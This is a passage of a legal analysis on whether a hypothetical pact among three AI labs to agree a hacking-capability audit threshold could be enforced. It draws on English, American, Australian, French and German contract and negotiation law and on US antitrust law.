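Judge Fuchsberg reasoned that freedom of contract includes the freedom not to contract, and that a court that picked a rent would be imposing its own idea of the bargain. The clause would have been valid if the lease had contained a method for working out the rent or tied it to an outside standard such as a consumer price index.

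The tenant had an expert's figure for the market rent. The court objected that neither side had agreed to accept such a figure, not that the figure was wrong. Lab B could therefore lose in a New York court even with an excellent expert report on the right hacking threshold.

Other American courts are less strict. The majority in *Joseph Martin* listed decisions from California, Ohio and three other states that reached the opposite result. Judge Jasen, dissenting, would have let a court fix a reasonable rent. In *Subcarrier Communications, Inc. v Satra Realty, LLC*, a New York appeal court said that judges do not apply the requirement "rigidly", and upheld a right to two five-year renewals at the original rent.

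### What can rescue an open term

English judges soon limited *May & Butcher*. In the House of Lords case *Hillas & Company Ltd v Arcos Ltd* (1932), a timber merchant had agreed to buy 22,000 standards (a measure of timber) of Russian softwood "of fair specification" for the 1930 season from Arcos, the English company through which the Soviet government traded. According to the report of the case on i-law, Hillas also had an option on another 100,000 standards in 1931, at 5% below the official price list. The timber came in different kinds, many qualities and a great number of sizes, and the option specified none of them.

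Late in 1930 Arcos sold its whole 1931 output to another buyer. Hillas sued, and Arcos first argued at the hearing on damages that there had never been a contract. The Court of Appeal accepted this, but the House of Lords restored an award of £30,000. Lord Wright found the document clumsy, but thought the two businesses had meant to make a contract and believed they had. People in the timber trade could work out what a fair specification was, and the parties had used the same words for the 1930 season without serious difficulty. The price depended on a published list, and the parties had not promised to agree on anything later.

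In *Foley v Classique Coaches* (1934) the parties had made that kind of promise. A landowner sold land to a coach company, which agreed to buy all its petrol from the seller at prices the two sides would settle in writing "from time to time". May & Butcher had lost on almost the same words, yet the Court of Appeal enforced the deal and implied a reasonable price, which an arbitrator could settle if the parties did not. The judges relied on the arbitration clause, the fact that the arrangement had already been running, and its place in a larger deal that included the land sale. May & Butcher's contract had an arbitration clause too, so that clause cannot be enough by itself. It would have been unfair to let the coach company keep the land and stop buying the petrol.

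Later judges reconciled the cases by asking what the parties meant to happen if their talks failed. In *BJ Aviation v Pool Aviation* (2002), an airport operator had a right to renew its agreement "subject to the re-negotiation of the rent". The Court of Appeal would not enforce it. Lord Justice Chadwick said that if each side remains free to agree or disagree in its own interest, a court has no bargain to enforce. If the parties instead meant that an objective measure could settle the open matter, the court can imply a fair or reasonable figure and work it out. Under *Mamidoil v OKTA* (2001), judges also try harder to save a long-term contract when one side has already had some of the benefit or has invested in reliance on it.

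Sometimes the parties agree on a method for setting a term and the method breaks down. The tenants of four industrial sites in Gloucester had options to buy the land at a price that two valuers would fix, one chosen by each side. If the valuers disagreed, they would appoint an umpire. The landlords refused to appoint their valuer and argued that without a price there was no contract. English courts had accepted that argument since 1807. In *Sudbrook Trading Estate v Eggleton* (1982, reported in Estates Gazette), the House of Lords overruled those decisions by four to one and ordered an inquiry into the fair value of the land.

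Lord Fraser reasoned that the valuers were only a means of finding a fair price, so the court could substitute another means when that one failed. He would have decided otherwise if the parties had picked a named valuer, or someone with special knowledge of the question, such as a company's auditor, because the choice of person might then be essential. Lord Diplock similarly distinguished valuers who apply the objective standards of their profession from an individual who fixes whatever price they personally think fit. Lord Russell, dissenting, objected that the parties had never agreed to a fair price, since "vendors and purchasers are normally greedy".

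A court can also save a term by finding a figure close to the missing one. In the Court of Appeal case *KSY Juice Blends UK Limited v Citrosuco GMBH* (2025), Citrosuco had agreed to buy orange pulp wash, an ingredient of orange-flavoured drinks, from KSY for three years. Citrosuco would pay an invoice price of €1,600 a tonne on 1,200 tonnes a year, and KSY would add free product to bring the real price down. For 400 of these tonnes the parties had agreed a real price of €1,350, so KSY had to deliver about 474 tonnes (400 × 1,600 ÷ 1,350). The other 800 had an "open price to be fixed latest by December of the previous year". Citrosuco's needs fell, the contract became unfavourable to it, and the parties never fixed the open price.

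The trial judge decided that this part was an agreement to agree, partly because pulp wash has no transparent market and its price depends on many things. The Court of Appeal disagreed. Evidence from Citrosuco's own expert showed that pulp wash sells for around 70% of the price of frozen concentrated orange juice, which does have a transparent market. Lord Justice Zacaroli therefore implied a term that, if the parties did not agree, the price would be a reasonable or market price. He did not think the lack of an arbitration clause mattered, since a court can apply objective criteria as well as an arbitrator can. The justices refused Citrosuco permission to appeal on 30 September 2025 because the case raised no point of law of general public importance, according to the UK Supreme Court's *KSY Juice Blends UK Limited (Respondent) v Citrosuco GmbH (Appellant)*. The Court of Appeal's decision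 therefore stands.

The most important passage in *KSY* for AI pacts is about when this approach stops working. If the parties knew, or ought to have known, that no objective standard was readily available, they must have meant to stay free to bargain in their own interests. Zacaroli's example was *Morris v Swanton Care* (2018), which Mondaq's *Court Of Appeal Holds SPA Earn Out Unenforceable* also describes. The seller of a business could provide consultancy services to it for four years and then for "such further period as shall reasonably be agreed". The court refused to pick a period because the two sides had different commercial interests and there was no length of time that everyone would recognise as reasonable.

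An intention to be bound does not solve this problem. In *Teekay Tankers v STX* (2017), a shipbuilder had granted options for further tankers, with delivery dates that the parties would agree when the buyer exercised an option. According to HSF Kramer's *High Court finds option agreement void for uncertainty* (2017), the judge accepted that they had meant to be bound, but still found the option agreement void because the dates were essential and he could not supply them. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Agreement to agree* explains why two possible terms failed. Delivery on the earliest date the shipbuilder could offer would have let one side set a date that both were meant to agree. Delivery on a reasonable date would have conflicted with the shipbuilder's promise to make its best efforts to deliver in 2016 or 2017.

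### The US and international rules

The Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that nearly every US state has adopted, allows more open terms than the judges did in *Joseph Martin*. Under section 2-204(3), a sale of goods does not fail for indefiniteness if the parties intended to make a contract and a court has a reasonably certain basis for a remedy. Under section 2-305, if the parties meant to make a contract, the buyer owes a reasonable price even where they promised to agree on one and failed, which is the opposite of the result in *May & Butcher*. If one side's fault prevents the parties from settling the price, the other can cancel the contract or set a reasonable price itself. But if the parties meant not to be bound until they had agreed on the price, there is no contract.

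An AI pact is not a sale of goods, so labs B and C could only ask a court to apply sales law by analogy. The majority in *Joseph Martin* declined to do that for a lease, although Judge Meyer, who agreed with the result, thought past dealings between a landlord and tenant could sometimes give meaning to an open rent. For contracts generally, section 204 of the *Restatement* lets a court supply a missing essential term that is reasonable in the circumstances, if the bargain is otherwise definite enough to be a contract. Speidel's *Restatement Second. Omitted Terms and Contract Method* uses this section as the "core" idea for studying the whole *Restatement*. Section 204 helps most when the parties forgot a term or didn't foresee needing it, but the three labs saw the gap and chose to settle it themselves.

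The UNIDROIT Principles, a set of international contract rules, apply mainly when the parties choose them or arbitrators adopt them. Under article 2.1.14, parties who intend to make a contract can do so even if they deliberately leave a term to further negotiation or to a third person. If the talks fail or the third person doesn't decide, the contract survives only if there is another way to make the term definite that is reasonable given the parties' intentions. Choosing these rules would let the labs avoid English courts' hostility to the words "to be agreed", but they would still need a reasonable fallback method for setting the threshold.

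### Whether a reasonable hacking score exists

*KSY* depended on the fact that anyone in the orange juice trade could look up the price of the concentrate and take 70% of it. A market price comes out of many sales between buyers and sellers with opposed interests, so a judge who finds one is reporting what other people have paid. Even when courts set the terms of patent licences, they can usually start from comparable licences that other companies have signed. Labs do not buy and sell hacking thresholds, so there is no market figure to look up. A judge who chose 10% over 40% would be deciding how much risk of computer break-ins people should accept in exchange for faster AI development.

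It is also unclear for whom the threshold should be reasonable. A fair price is fair to the buyer and the seller, but a hacking threshold mostly protects hospitals, banks and other potential victims who never signed the pact. A threshold that is fair among the labs might slow them all equally, while the right one for the public might slow almost only lab A, because it has the strongest model. Lab A would argue that this is a clash of commercial interests like the one in *Morris*, and that the judge should not resolve it.

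Labs B and C could reply that developers' published safety frameworks supply a standard. If these frameworks required outside review at roughly the same level of ability, a judge could use that level much as the Court of Appeal used the price of juice concentrate. At present they do not, because developers measure different things. Someone would also have to convert each measure into a success rate on this test.

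A framework is more useful against the company that wrote it. If lab A's own framework requires an audit for any model that can attack a company network without human help, lab A will struggle to persuade a judge that no sensible threshold could catch its model. Lab A could rewrite the framework before the trial, but the timing would probably make a judge suspicious. Arcos also published its own price list, but it could not raise those prices for Hillas without raising them for its other customers. A developer has no comparable reason to avoid relaxing its framework, except the harm to its reputation.

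Technical standards are a better prospect in the long run. Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold that applies as soon as a model's success rate is distinguishable from zero. That rule is precise enough for a court to apply, but for now it is only one research group's proposal. If a standards body published such a rule and most developers followed it, labs B and C could prove an accepted standard, as Hillas could prove the customs of the timber trade.

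Lord Fraser's speech in *Sudbrook* offers some support for this kind of change. He thought the old rule about valuers might have made sense in the early nineteenth century, when their profession and its methods were less well established, but that by 1982 a court could determine a fair valuation. AI testing could develop in the same way. However, under *KSY* the answer depends on what the parties knew or should have known about the available standards, which most naturally means when they signed. A standard that appears in 2029 would probably not make a 2026 promise enforceable unless the parties had written that they would follow later standards.

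The best argument that judges are competent to supply a threshold is that they can hear expert evidence. They routinely rely on expert witnesses for technical questions, and in negligence cases they decide how much care was reasonable without a market to consult. But a judge in a negligence case decides only whether one defendant did too little on one occasion, while a judge supplying a threshold would be writing a rule to govern three competitors for years. The experts in *KSY* also had a trade figure to converge on, and KSY's expert eventually abandoned his own numbers for those of the other side's expert. Experts on AI could tell a judge how often a model with a 25% success rate on the test would break into a real company's network. They have no special authority on what rate is acceptable, so the labs have to set that rate in the pact if they want a court to do the rest.

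### The three versions in court

Under Version 1, the bare promise, labs B and C would almost certainly lose. The labs wrote that they "will agree" the rate, and nothing in the clause suggests that any of them would accept somebody else's figure. They have no past dealings like the 1930 timber season, no arbitration clause, and no completed part of the bargain that lab A could unfairly keep. An English judge would want to uphold a deal that three businesses had meant to be binding, but *Teekay* shows that wanting to is not enough. In New York, *Joseph Martin* points to the same result. Adding the word "reasonable" would help little, because there is no figure that everyone would recognise as reasonable, which is the problem that defeated the seller in *Morris*. Lab A could therefore keep training its model without an audit, unless it had a separate duty to negotiate.

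**Version 2, the promise with a criterion,** is hard to decide. The rate must be low enough that a model scoring below it could not reliably break into a company network with ordinary defences. Lab A would argue that this only limits what the labs may agree, and that no court can tell whether they would have chosen 1% or 5%.

Labs B and C have a good answer, because the criterion sets a ceiling on any rate that the labs could properly have agreed. A model that scores above the ceiling is therefore above every threshold that the pact allows, and a judge could find a breach without choosing a number. The *Restatement* requires only a basis for finding a breach and giving a remedy, and the criterion is the kind of outside standard that would have saved the New York lease. "Reliably" and "ordinary defences" are loose terms, but experts can give evidence about the defences that companies usually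 have. By choosing those words, the labs also made the judgement about acceptable risk that a court could not make for them.

A court in either place would probably enforce version 2, though a strict judge could decide that "will agree" left each lab free to refuse. Even if the court enforced it, labs B and C might lose, because they would have to prove that the ceiling lies below 25%, the success rate of lab A's new model. If honest engineers can put the ceiling anywhere from 5% to 30%, the model falls within the disputed range. Labs B and C would have a much easier case against a model with a success rate of 60%.

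A court should enforce version 3, the promise with an expert. The rate no longer depends on the labs' agreement, because the president of a named professional body appoints an expert and the labs have promised to accept the result. Viscount Dunedin allowed this arrangement in 1929.

The labs were right to settle the appointment process in the clause itself. In *Salem v Salem* (2024), family members dividing up a business had promised to use "reasonable endeavours" to agree a binding process for expert determination. Although they had listed the steps it might include, the High Court refused to enforce the promise because they had only described what they hoped to agree, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *High Court rules that "reasonable endeavours" did not save an agreement* (2025).

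Version 3 gives the expert no criterion, but it is probably still enforceable. Reed Smith's *Renegotiation clause in contract not void for uncertainty* (2017) describes an English judgment under which a third party who must settle new terms without set parameters can be guided by the contract and its circumstances. The judge stressed that the agreement was long-term, and might have been less willing to uphold a short contract that neither side had substantially performed. Because the labs chose an audit instead of a ban, their expert could at least infer that the threshold should catch models that are worrying but not necessarily too dangerous to train.

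The lack of a criterion matters more if the professional body refuses to appoint anyone. The court in *Sudbrook* could replace the missing valuers because valuers apply an objective standard. A judge has no such standard for a hacking threshold, and might decide that the labs had trusted the judgement of that particular body's appointee. If version 3 also contained the criterion from version 2, the judge could apply it.

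Even a valid expert clause would not make lab A's training in July a breach, because on 1 July there is only a right to have an expert set the rate, and the clause gives the expert no deadline. If the expert later chooses 10%, lab A will need an audit before it trains the model any further. Lab A can't block the process by ignoring it. Lord Fraser thought the Gloucester landlords had an implied duty to cooperate in making the valuation work, and a lab that withheld its test data from the expert would probably be breaking a similar duty.

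### Whether the rest of the pact survives

Severance is the removal of an invalid term from a contract. It often works when the term is a small part of the deal. In *Richardson v Smith* (1870), which Lord Fraser discussed in *Sudbrook*, the buyer of a valuable estate had also agreed to take some furniture at a valuation. The seller refused to appoint a valuer and then refused to complete any part of the sale. The court ordered the sale of the estate without the furniture. Lord Hatherley pointed out that sellers could otherwise add a valuation clause for some minor item and use it to escape the contract whenever they liked. A lab could use a threshold that it never intended to settle in the same way.

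In *Nicolene v Simmonds* (1953), a sale of steel bars was subject to "the usual conditions of acceptance", but there were no usual conditions. The Court of Appeal ignored the phrase and enforced the sale. Lord Justice Denning distinguished a meaningless clause, which a court can often ignore, from a clause the parties have yet to agree, which may mean they have no contract at all. An unsettled threshold is the second kind, so lab A can argue that the whole pact is unenforceable.

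That argument should succeed if the threshold is the main purpose of the pact, as it appears to be for labs A, B and C. The audit promise can't be enforced on its own, because without a threshold nothing triggers an audit. If the labs had also promised to report security incidents to one another and to build ways to shut down their models, a court would probably enforce those promises, because the labs could perform them without a threshold. Lab A's best reply would be that it agreed to share sensitive reports only because its rivals were accepting a common limit.

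The labs could answer this in advance by writing that the other promises stand if one fails. KSY and Citrosuco had such a clause, and both accepted that their contract was enforceable for the 400 tonnes a year with an agreed price. The trial judge thought this made it less important to uphold the agreement for the other 800 tonnes. The Court of Appeal disagreed and treated the agreed terms as a reason to try harder to uphold the rest.

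## When the parties must keep negotiating

A court that cannot choose a threshold for labs A, B and C may still be able to enforce a duty to negotiate one in good faith, which means taking part honestly in talks without promising that they will succeed. Lab B proposed 10%, lab C proposed 40%, and lab A answered neither. If lab A had this duty, its silence would breach it, even though nobody knows what number the talks would have produced. American judges often enforce such a duty, but English judges mostly refuse to. French and German law impose a version of it on parties who have not signed anything yet.

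### Why English judges refuse

In *Hillas*, the 1932 timber case, Lord Wright thought that a promise to negotiate could itself be a contract, though a claimant might recover almost nothing for its breach. The Court of Appeal rejected his view in *Courtney & Fairbairn v Tolaini Brothers* (1975). Lord Denning said that such a promise was too uncertain to be binding, because no court could tell whether the talks would have succeeded, or on what terms.

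The leading authority is now the House of Lords' decision in *Walford and Others v Miles and Another* (1992). Mr and Mrs Miles were selling a photographic processing business in London. In March 1987 they agreed in principle to sell it to the Walford brothers for £2 million, and Mr Miles promised to stop dealing with anyone else if the brothers' bank confirmed that it would lend them the money. The bank confirmed this, but within two weeks the couple had decided to sell for the same price to a company linked to their own auditors. The brothers said the business was really worth about £3 million and sued for the difference. Mr Miles's promise did not say how long it lasted, so they argued that it contained an unwritten duty to keep negotiating in good faith.

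Lord Ackner rejected the argument, calling a duty to negotiate in good faith "inherently repugnant to the adversarial position of the parties". He reasoned that a negotiator may pursue its own interests as long as it doesn't misrepresent anything, and that threatening to leave is an ordinary way of getting a better offer. He also thought the duty unworkable, because a seller would never know when it was free to leave, and a court would have to decide whether the seller's private reason for leaving was proper. The brothers kept only the £700 for wasted expenses that the trial judge had awarded for misrepresentation.

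Lord Ackner did accept that a promise not to negotiate with anyone else for a fixed period, called a lock-out agreement, can be a contract. A court can enforce it because it only forbids something and has an end date. Rival labs could similarly promise not to train any model that scores above, say, 20% until a fixed date while they negotiate the permanent figure. That promise would not force lab A to negotiate, but it would remove most of the advantage of refusing to.

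### Where English judges have relented

The Walfords had no concluded contract and no written promise to negotiate. Both were present in *Petromec Inc & Ors v Petroleo Brasileiro SA Petrobras & Ors* (2005), where the Petrobras group had promised in a signed contract to negotiate in good faith over the extra cost of upgrading an oil platform for a different oilfield. The Court of Appeal decided that the disputed talks fell outside that clause, so what Lord Justice Longmore went on to say about enforcing it does not bind later judges. He took the traditional objections in turn:

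- **It is only an agreement to agree.** He thought this carried little weight, because the promise was part of a larger contract that everyone accepted was binding.
- **Nobody can measure the loss.** A court could work out the reasonable cost of the upgrade, and honest talks would probably have ended close to that figure.
- **Nobody can tell good faith from bad.** He found this the hardest objection, but did not think difficulty justified refusing to enforce every such clause. The trial court was going to have to examine why the talks ended anyway, because Petromec also alleged fraud.

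His answer about loss depends on a court being able to calculate a reasonable cost, and a hacking threshold has no equivalent. *Petromec* is therefore least useful to labs B and C, and most useful to parties whose missing term a court could have supplied anyway.

English judges soon became cautious again. In 2012 the Court of Appeal in *Barbudev v Eurocom* and the High Court in *Shaker v Vistajet* refused to enforce written promises to negotiate in good faith, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *The status of express obligations to negotiate in good faith* (2012).

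The clearest exception came two years later in the High Court's *Emirates Trading Agency LLC v Prime Mineral Exports Private Ltd* (2014). A buyer of iron ore had failed to take its shipments, and the seller claimed about $45 million. Their contract required them to try to settle any dispute "by friendly discussion", and allowed arbitration if they found no solution in four continuous weeks. The buyer argued that the arbitrators could not hear the claim because the parties had never held four weeks of talks. Mr Justice Teare held that the clause was enforceable, but that the parties had talked enough to satisfy it. Building Law Monthly's *Time limited obligation to seek to resolve a dispute by friendly discussions* notes that he preferred Commonwealth decisions to the more orthodox English ones.

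*Emirates* is of limited use to labs B and C. The talks in that case concerned a claim under an existing contract, whereas the labs would be negotiating a new limit. The clause also only controlled when arbitration could start, and nobody had to pay damages for refusing to talk. Still, the case shows that a fixed period and a defined next step largely answer Lord Ackner's worry about when a party may leave the talks.

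English law on sham talks is less settled. Estates Gazette reports a claim that one side's negotiations and lock-out agreements had been a pretence. The judge dismissed the claim, but noted that Lord Ackner had not been discussing sham negotiations in *Walford v. Miles*. Mills and Loveridge, in *The Uncertain Future of Walford v. Miles*, cite later decisions about mediation to argue that Lord Ackner's reasoning was faulty. Only the Supreme Court can overrule the decision, so a drafter should assume for now that a bare promise to negotiate is unenforceable in England.

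### Promises to try

Instead of promising to negotiate, parties often promise to use "best endeavours" or "reasonable endeavours" to reach a result. Roughly, best endeavours means taking every reasonable step, while a party that owes reasonable endeavours may have to take only one sensible course. The judge George Leggatt said in his lecture *Negotiation in Good Faith* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2018) that such clauses were unusual in commercial contracts twenty or thirty years earlier but had become an everyday occurrence.

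Courts enforce promises to use best endeavours when the goal is clear. In *Jet2.com v Blackpool Airport* (2012), the airport had promised to use best endeavours to promote the airline's low-cost services. For about four years it handled Jet2.com's early and late flights outside its normal opening hours, then refused to continue because it was losing money. A majority of the Court of Appeal held that the airport had to accept the flights, even at a loss. Lord Justice Longmore said that a best-endeavours promise is usually enforceable unless its object is too vague or the parties have given no criteria for judging whether someone has tried hard enough.

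In December 2024, the High Court applied his test in *Salem v Salem* (2024 EWHC 3311), which concerned a family's promise to agree on an expert process. Even if this goal was clear enough, the judge could find no objective way to measure the effort to reach agreement, because a negotiator entitled to pursue its own interests can reasonably take almost any position. Mondaq contrasts this with *Astor v Atalaya Mining* (2017), where a mining company had promised to try to obtain a loan from outside lenders. A court can check whether a borrower approached enough banks and offered them normal terms, but it has no similar checklist for two parties bargaining with each other.

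A pact could require lab A to use best endeavours to have AISI test its model by 31 March 2027. A judge could then look at when the lab applied, what access it offered and whether it answered AISI's questions. But the judge in *Salem* would probably have refused to enforce a promise to use best endeavours to agree a rate with labs B and C.

The *Salem* clause also had a deadline, 1 February 2017, and the judge thought the duty would have ended then even if it had been binding. Norton Rose Fulbright explains that the *Astor* judge had treated a similar date as a target, because restarting a mine is complex and the date was likely to slip. The labs' pact could be read either way, because "by 30 June 2027" could mean that the talks end that day or that they continue but are overdue. If they end, lab A's silence in July is no breach, and labs B and C can complain only about its conduct up to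 30 June.

### Australia: a promise to behave in a certain way

The most direct reply to Lord Ackner is the New South Wales Court of Appeal's decision in *United Group Rail Services Limited v Rail Corporation New South Wales* (2009). A train builder and the state railway had agreed that senior representatives would "meet and undertake genuine and good faith negotiations" over any dispute. If they did not resolve the dispute within 14 days, the contract sent it to mediation and then arbitration. The builder wanted to avoid arbitration, so it argued that the negotiation clause was too uncertain to enforce and that the arbitration clause was therefore unenforceable too.

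Justice Allsop, with whom the other two judges agreed, thought Lord Ackner had assumed his conclusion. A negotiator may leave for any reason unless it has promised otherwise, as these parties had. An agreement to agree fails because a term is missing, but a promise to negotiate is a promise to behave in a certain way, which a court can enforce if it can recognise that behaviour. Courts already judge honesty in many other settings. He accepted that bad faith would often be hard to prove, but did not think this made the promise meaningless.

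The railway dispute concerned rights that the contract had already fixed, and he declined to decide whether the same words would work in talks to create a new deal. *Coal Cliff Collieries v Sijehama* (1991) had involved such talks. Three companies planning a coal mine had promised to "proceed in good faith to consult together" on a detailed agreement. They negotiated intensively for 16 months, then on and off for years, until one withdrew. The court refused to enforce the promise. Justice Kirby thought some promises to negotiate could bind, but that no judge could know how mining executives would have settled so many open points. Justice Handley thought all such promises were illusory, because a court can never say that good faith requires a party to accept a particular offer.

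The labs' clause is more like the one in the coal mine case than the one in the railway dispute, because each lab would be negotiating a new limit on its business. But the labs have left only one number open and set a date, so an Australian judge who agreed with Kirby would have much less to guess at.

### The United States: Type I and Type II agreements

American courts are most willing to enforce a duty to keep negotiating when the parties have already settled the outline of a deal. The usual starting point is the Southern District of New York's *Teachers Ins. and Annuity Ass'n v. Tribune Co* (1987). In 1982 Teachers, a pension provider, agreed to lend $76 million for 14 years to Tribune, which owned the New York *Daily News*. Their letters called this a "binding agreement" but left many minor terms for the final documents. Interest rates then fell sharply, so Tribune could borrow more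 cheaply elsewhere. It refused to meet Teachers unless the loan became conditional on Tribune being able to keep the debt off its balance sheet, a condition that was not in the letters.

Judge Leval distinguished two kinds of preliminary agreement, which later courts named Type I and Type II. In a Type I agreement, the parties have settled everything they think needs negotiating and only want to put it in a more formal document, so either side can demand performance at once. In a Type II agreement, they have settled the main terms and bound themselves to negotiate the rest in good faith. Neither side may abandon the talks or insist on conditions that conflict with the settled terms, but neither can demand the final deal. He found that Tribune had made a Type II agreement and broken it.

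Courts strongly presume that an agreement with open terms is not binding. Judge Leval weighed the *Winston* factors differently when deciding whether the parties had overcome this presumption, because open terms are normal in an agreement to negotiate them.

| Factor | Teachers and Tribune | Labs A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Language | "Binding agreement", "accepted and agreed to" | "Will agree"; no honour clause |
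| Context | Tribune urgently wanted a firm commitment after five other lenders had refused | Each lab wanted its rivals under the same limit |
| Open terms | Minor and conventional | Only one, but the most important |
| Part performance | Teachers set aside money for the loan | Little, unless the labs have begun sharing test results |
| Custom | Lenders often treat such letters as binding | None yet; most AI pacts are not contracts |

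The open term is the main problem for labs B and C. Judge Leval accepted that an agreement can be too fragmentary to bind anyone, and thought the loan letters would have been illusory if the parties had not settled the basic terms of a mortgage on which the deal depended. Lab A would argue that an agreement about a threshold is just as empty if the threshold itself is missing. Labs B and C could reply that all three labs settled the difficult parts, which were the test, its budget and the audit. Their case is reasonable, and better than the one they have in England. In *IDT v Tyco* (2009), New York's highest court accepted the reasoning behind Type II, although it did not find the rigid labels useful.

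### France, Germany and the UNIDROIT Principles

French and German law impose duties on parties who negotiate, even if they never promised to do so. Article 1112 of the French Civil Code leaves parties free to start, conduct and end talks, but requires good faith throughout. A party at fault must pay for the harm it caused, but not for the profits the other side expected from the deal. Sections 241 and 311 of the German Civil Code require negotiating parties to respect each other's interests. Under these sections, a party that leads the other to believe a contract is certain, then leaves without good reason, may have to pay the other's expenses.

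The German rule fits lab A's conduct poorly, because a company that doesn't answer emails is unlikely to persuade anyone that a deal is certain. Labs B and C would do better to rely on the signed pact, since German law also requires parties to perform a contract in good faith. Having an office in Paris or Munich is not enough to make either country's rule apply. EU courts normally decide a claim about failed negotiations under the law that would have governed the planned contract, so labs negotiating under New York law would usually face New York rules.

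Under Article 2.1.15 of the UNIDROIT Principles, nobody is liable merely for failing to agree, but a party that negotiates or breaks off talks in bad faith must compensate the other. A party acts in bad faith if it begins or continues talks while intending not to reach an agreement.

### What breaks the duty, and how to prove it

Refusing to meet is the easiest breach to prove. Teachers had asked Tribune for a meeting to settle every open point, and Tribune replied that meeting would be pointless unless its new condition was settled first. In the related case of *Teachers v Butler* (1986), a property developer rejected a clause about early repayment, made no counteroffer and would not discuss it further. He may have been entitled to reject the clause, but the judge held that he had to keep negotiating. A claimant needs a dated invitation, a specific proposal and the reply, or evidence that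 no reply came.

A party breaches if it refuses to continue unless settled terms are changed, as Tribune did, and as the drug company SIGA did when it demanded far better terms than those in an agreed term sheet (*SIGA v PharmAthene*). Proposing a change is not in itself a breach. In *IDT v Tyco*, a telecoms company had sent drafts that conflicted with an earlier settlement, but the court found no breach because nothing showed that the company had refused to negotiate over them. Lab A could therefore ask for a smaller token budget for the hacking test, which would lower its model's score, but it could not refuse to discuss the threshold until the others accepted that budget.

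Stalling is harder to prove, because talks between large companies are slow even when everyone is sincere. One late reply means little, so a court would look for a pattern, such as repeatedly requesting information that a lab already has, or sending negotiators with no authority to agree to anything. It would also ask who gained from the delay. If lab A had reserved computing power for a July training run and began cancelling meetings in May, the reservation would be useful evidence. Judges in the loan cases inferred part of the borrowers' motive from the fall in interest rates, but only after finding that the borrowers had refused to negotiate.

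A party can also attend every meeting and negotiate only for show. Justice Allsop gave the example of a company that had already decided not to settle a good claim but pretended to negotiate, to push its opponent into an arbitration the opponent could not afford. In a case France's highest civil court decided in 2003, the owners of a business let the clothing company Alain Manoukian believe that only their accountant's absence was delaying the sale, although they had already agreed to sell to someone else. They had to pay Manoukian's wasted costs.

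Proof that a party only pretended to negotiate is usually in its internal messages. English and American courts can force a company to hand these over, while French and German courts order much less disclosure. Even in England, a judge may be unable to see offers to settle an existing dispute, because these are normally confidential. Minutes can also be disputed. After the iron ore meetings in *Emirates*, the buyer circulated a minute praising the seller's positive attitude, and the seller replied within days that this was an attempt to "create a false record". Labs that expect trouble should have a neutral secretary send minutes to everyone for correction the same week.

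Honest disagreement over the threshold is not a breach in any of these systems. Lab A may say that 10% is too strict, hold out for 50%, and admit that it prefers a lenient threshold because its own model is closest to the limit. An internal memo stating that a 10% threshold would delay the company by three months is evidence of ordinary self-interest, whereas a memo telling the negotiators to keep the others talking until training had finished would be evidence of bad faith. Proposing 95% would look suspicious, but a judge would be reluctant to infer bad faith from a number alone.

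Version 2 of the labs' clause gives a judge a firmer basis for a ruling, because its criterion sets a maximum rate. If lab A insisted on a rate that its own engineers believed was above that maximum, it would be rejecting a term the labs had already settled, much as Tribune did.

### The silence of lab A

None of the three versions contains an express promise to negotiate. This hardly matters under version 3, because labs B and C can go to the expert. Under version 1, an English judge would almost certainly not add such a promise, so lab A could ignore both proposals without legal consequences. A New York judge could read "will agree by 30 June 2027" as requiring the labs to try to agree. If so, lab A's months of silence after two concrete proposals would be a clear breach. Its conduct would be worse than that of the developer in *Butler*, who at least rejected what the lender proposed.

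If the duty applied only until 30 June, labs B and C should have pressed lab A in writing before then. Even a successful claim might win them little, because lab A could have kept to its duty by attending, explaining its objections and honestly refusing anything below 50%. It could then still have trained its model, which was at 25%, without an audit. The duty protects labs B and C's chance of a threshold, and the value of that chance is a question of damages.

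### Two labs and a holdout

In most of these cases only two sides were negotiating. With three labs, each owes the duty to both of the others, so lab A cannot excuse its silence by saying that labs B and C disagreed with each other. But the gap between 10% and 40% does let lab A argue that the talks would have failed even if it had taken part, and that its silence therefore caused the others no loss. Labs B and C could weaken this argument by narrowing the gap and recording the result.

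Suppose Labs B and C settle on 20%. "The labs will agree" most naturally means all three, so two labs cannot set the threshold by majority, and the third can block it by holding out honestly for as long as the talks last. Labs B and C can make a separate contract that binds only themselves. They would be accepting a limit that doesn't bind the strongest lab, which is a good reason to make the contract temporary.

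A separate deal could also put labs B and C in breach. Meeting without lab A is not bad faith in itself, and a joint proposal of 20% is a normal way to move the talks forward. But they risk a breach if they also promise each other to reject every other figure, because neither could then negotiate honestly with lab A. They could avoid this by stating in the deal that lab A may join at any time and that the rate stays open to discussion until the pact's deadline.

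If lab A walks out, lab C may no longer want a limit either. It could fairly say that it signed up for a limit on all three labs, and that restraining only two would help the leader. A judge would probably not treat that as bad faith if lab C was willing to negotiate until lab A left. One lab's refusal can therefore release the others, even though only the lab that refused has broken its promise.

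## Whether competition law makes the agreement void

Suppose the three labs' pact is a contract, an expert has set the rate at 10%, and lab A keeps training its 25% model without an audit. Lab A can still argue that rivals who promise one another to stop at a threshold have formed a cartel, and that a court can't enforce a cartel's rules. Drafting the threshold clearly doesn't defeat this argument, and it makes the restriction easier to prove.

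### Agreements to hold back output

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Read literally, that would outlaw many ordinary business deals, so courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints. Some agreements between competitors, including price fixing and bare limits on output, are illegal per se, so courts condemn them without hearing any justification. Courts judge most others under the rule of reason, which requires the claimant to show serious harm to competition. The defendants can answer with benefits to competition, and the claimant can reply that a milder restriction would have achieved them. Claimants lose most rule-of-reason cases, so the result often depends on which category the court chooses.

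Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court could treat a coordinated pause as illegal per se, because in form it is an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products. Labs A, B and C's clause is milder, because it delays one model until an auditor has examined it. Labs B and C could also argue that a model in training is not yet a product, and that each lab stays free to sell its existing models at any price. A court might then apply the rule of reason instead, but that is a guess, because courts have little experience with agreements to limit AI training.

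Safety is hard to use as a justification even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v United States* (1978), a professional body barred its members from discussing fees with a client who had not yet chosen an engineer. It argued that price competition would endanger the public by encouraging cheap, careless designs. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so a defendant may argue that its rule helps competition but not that competition is harmful. The Court added that an exception for dangerous products would amount to repealing the statute.

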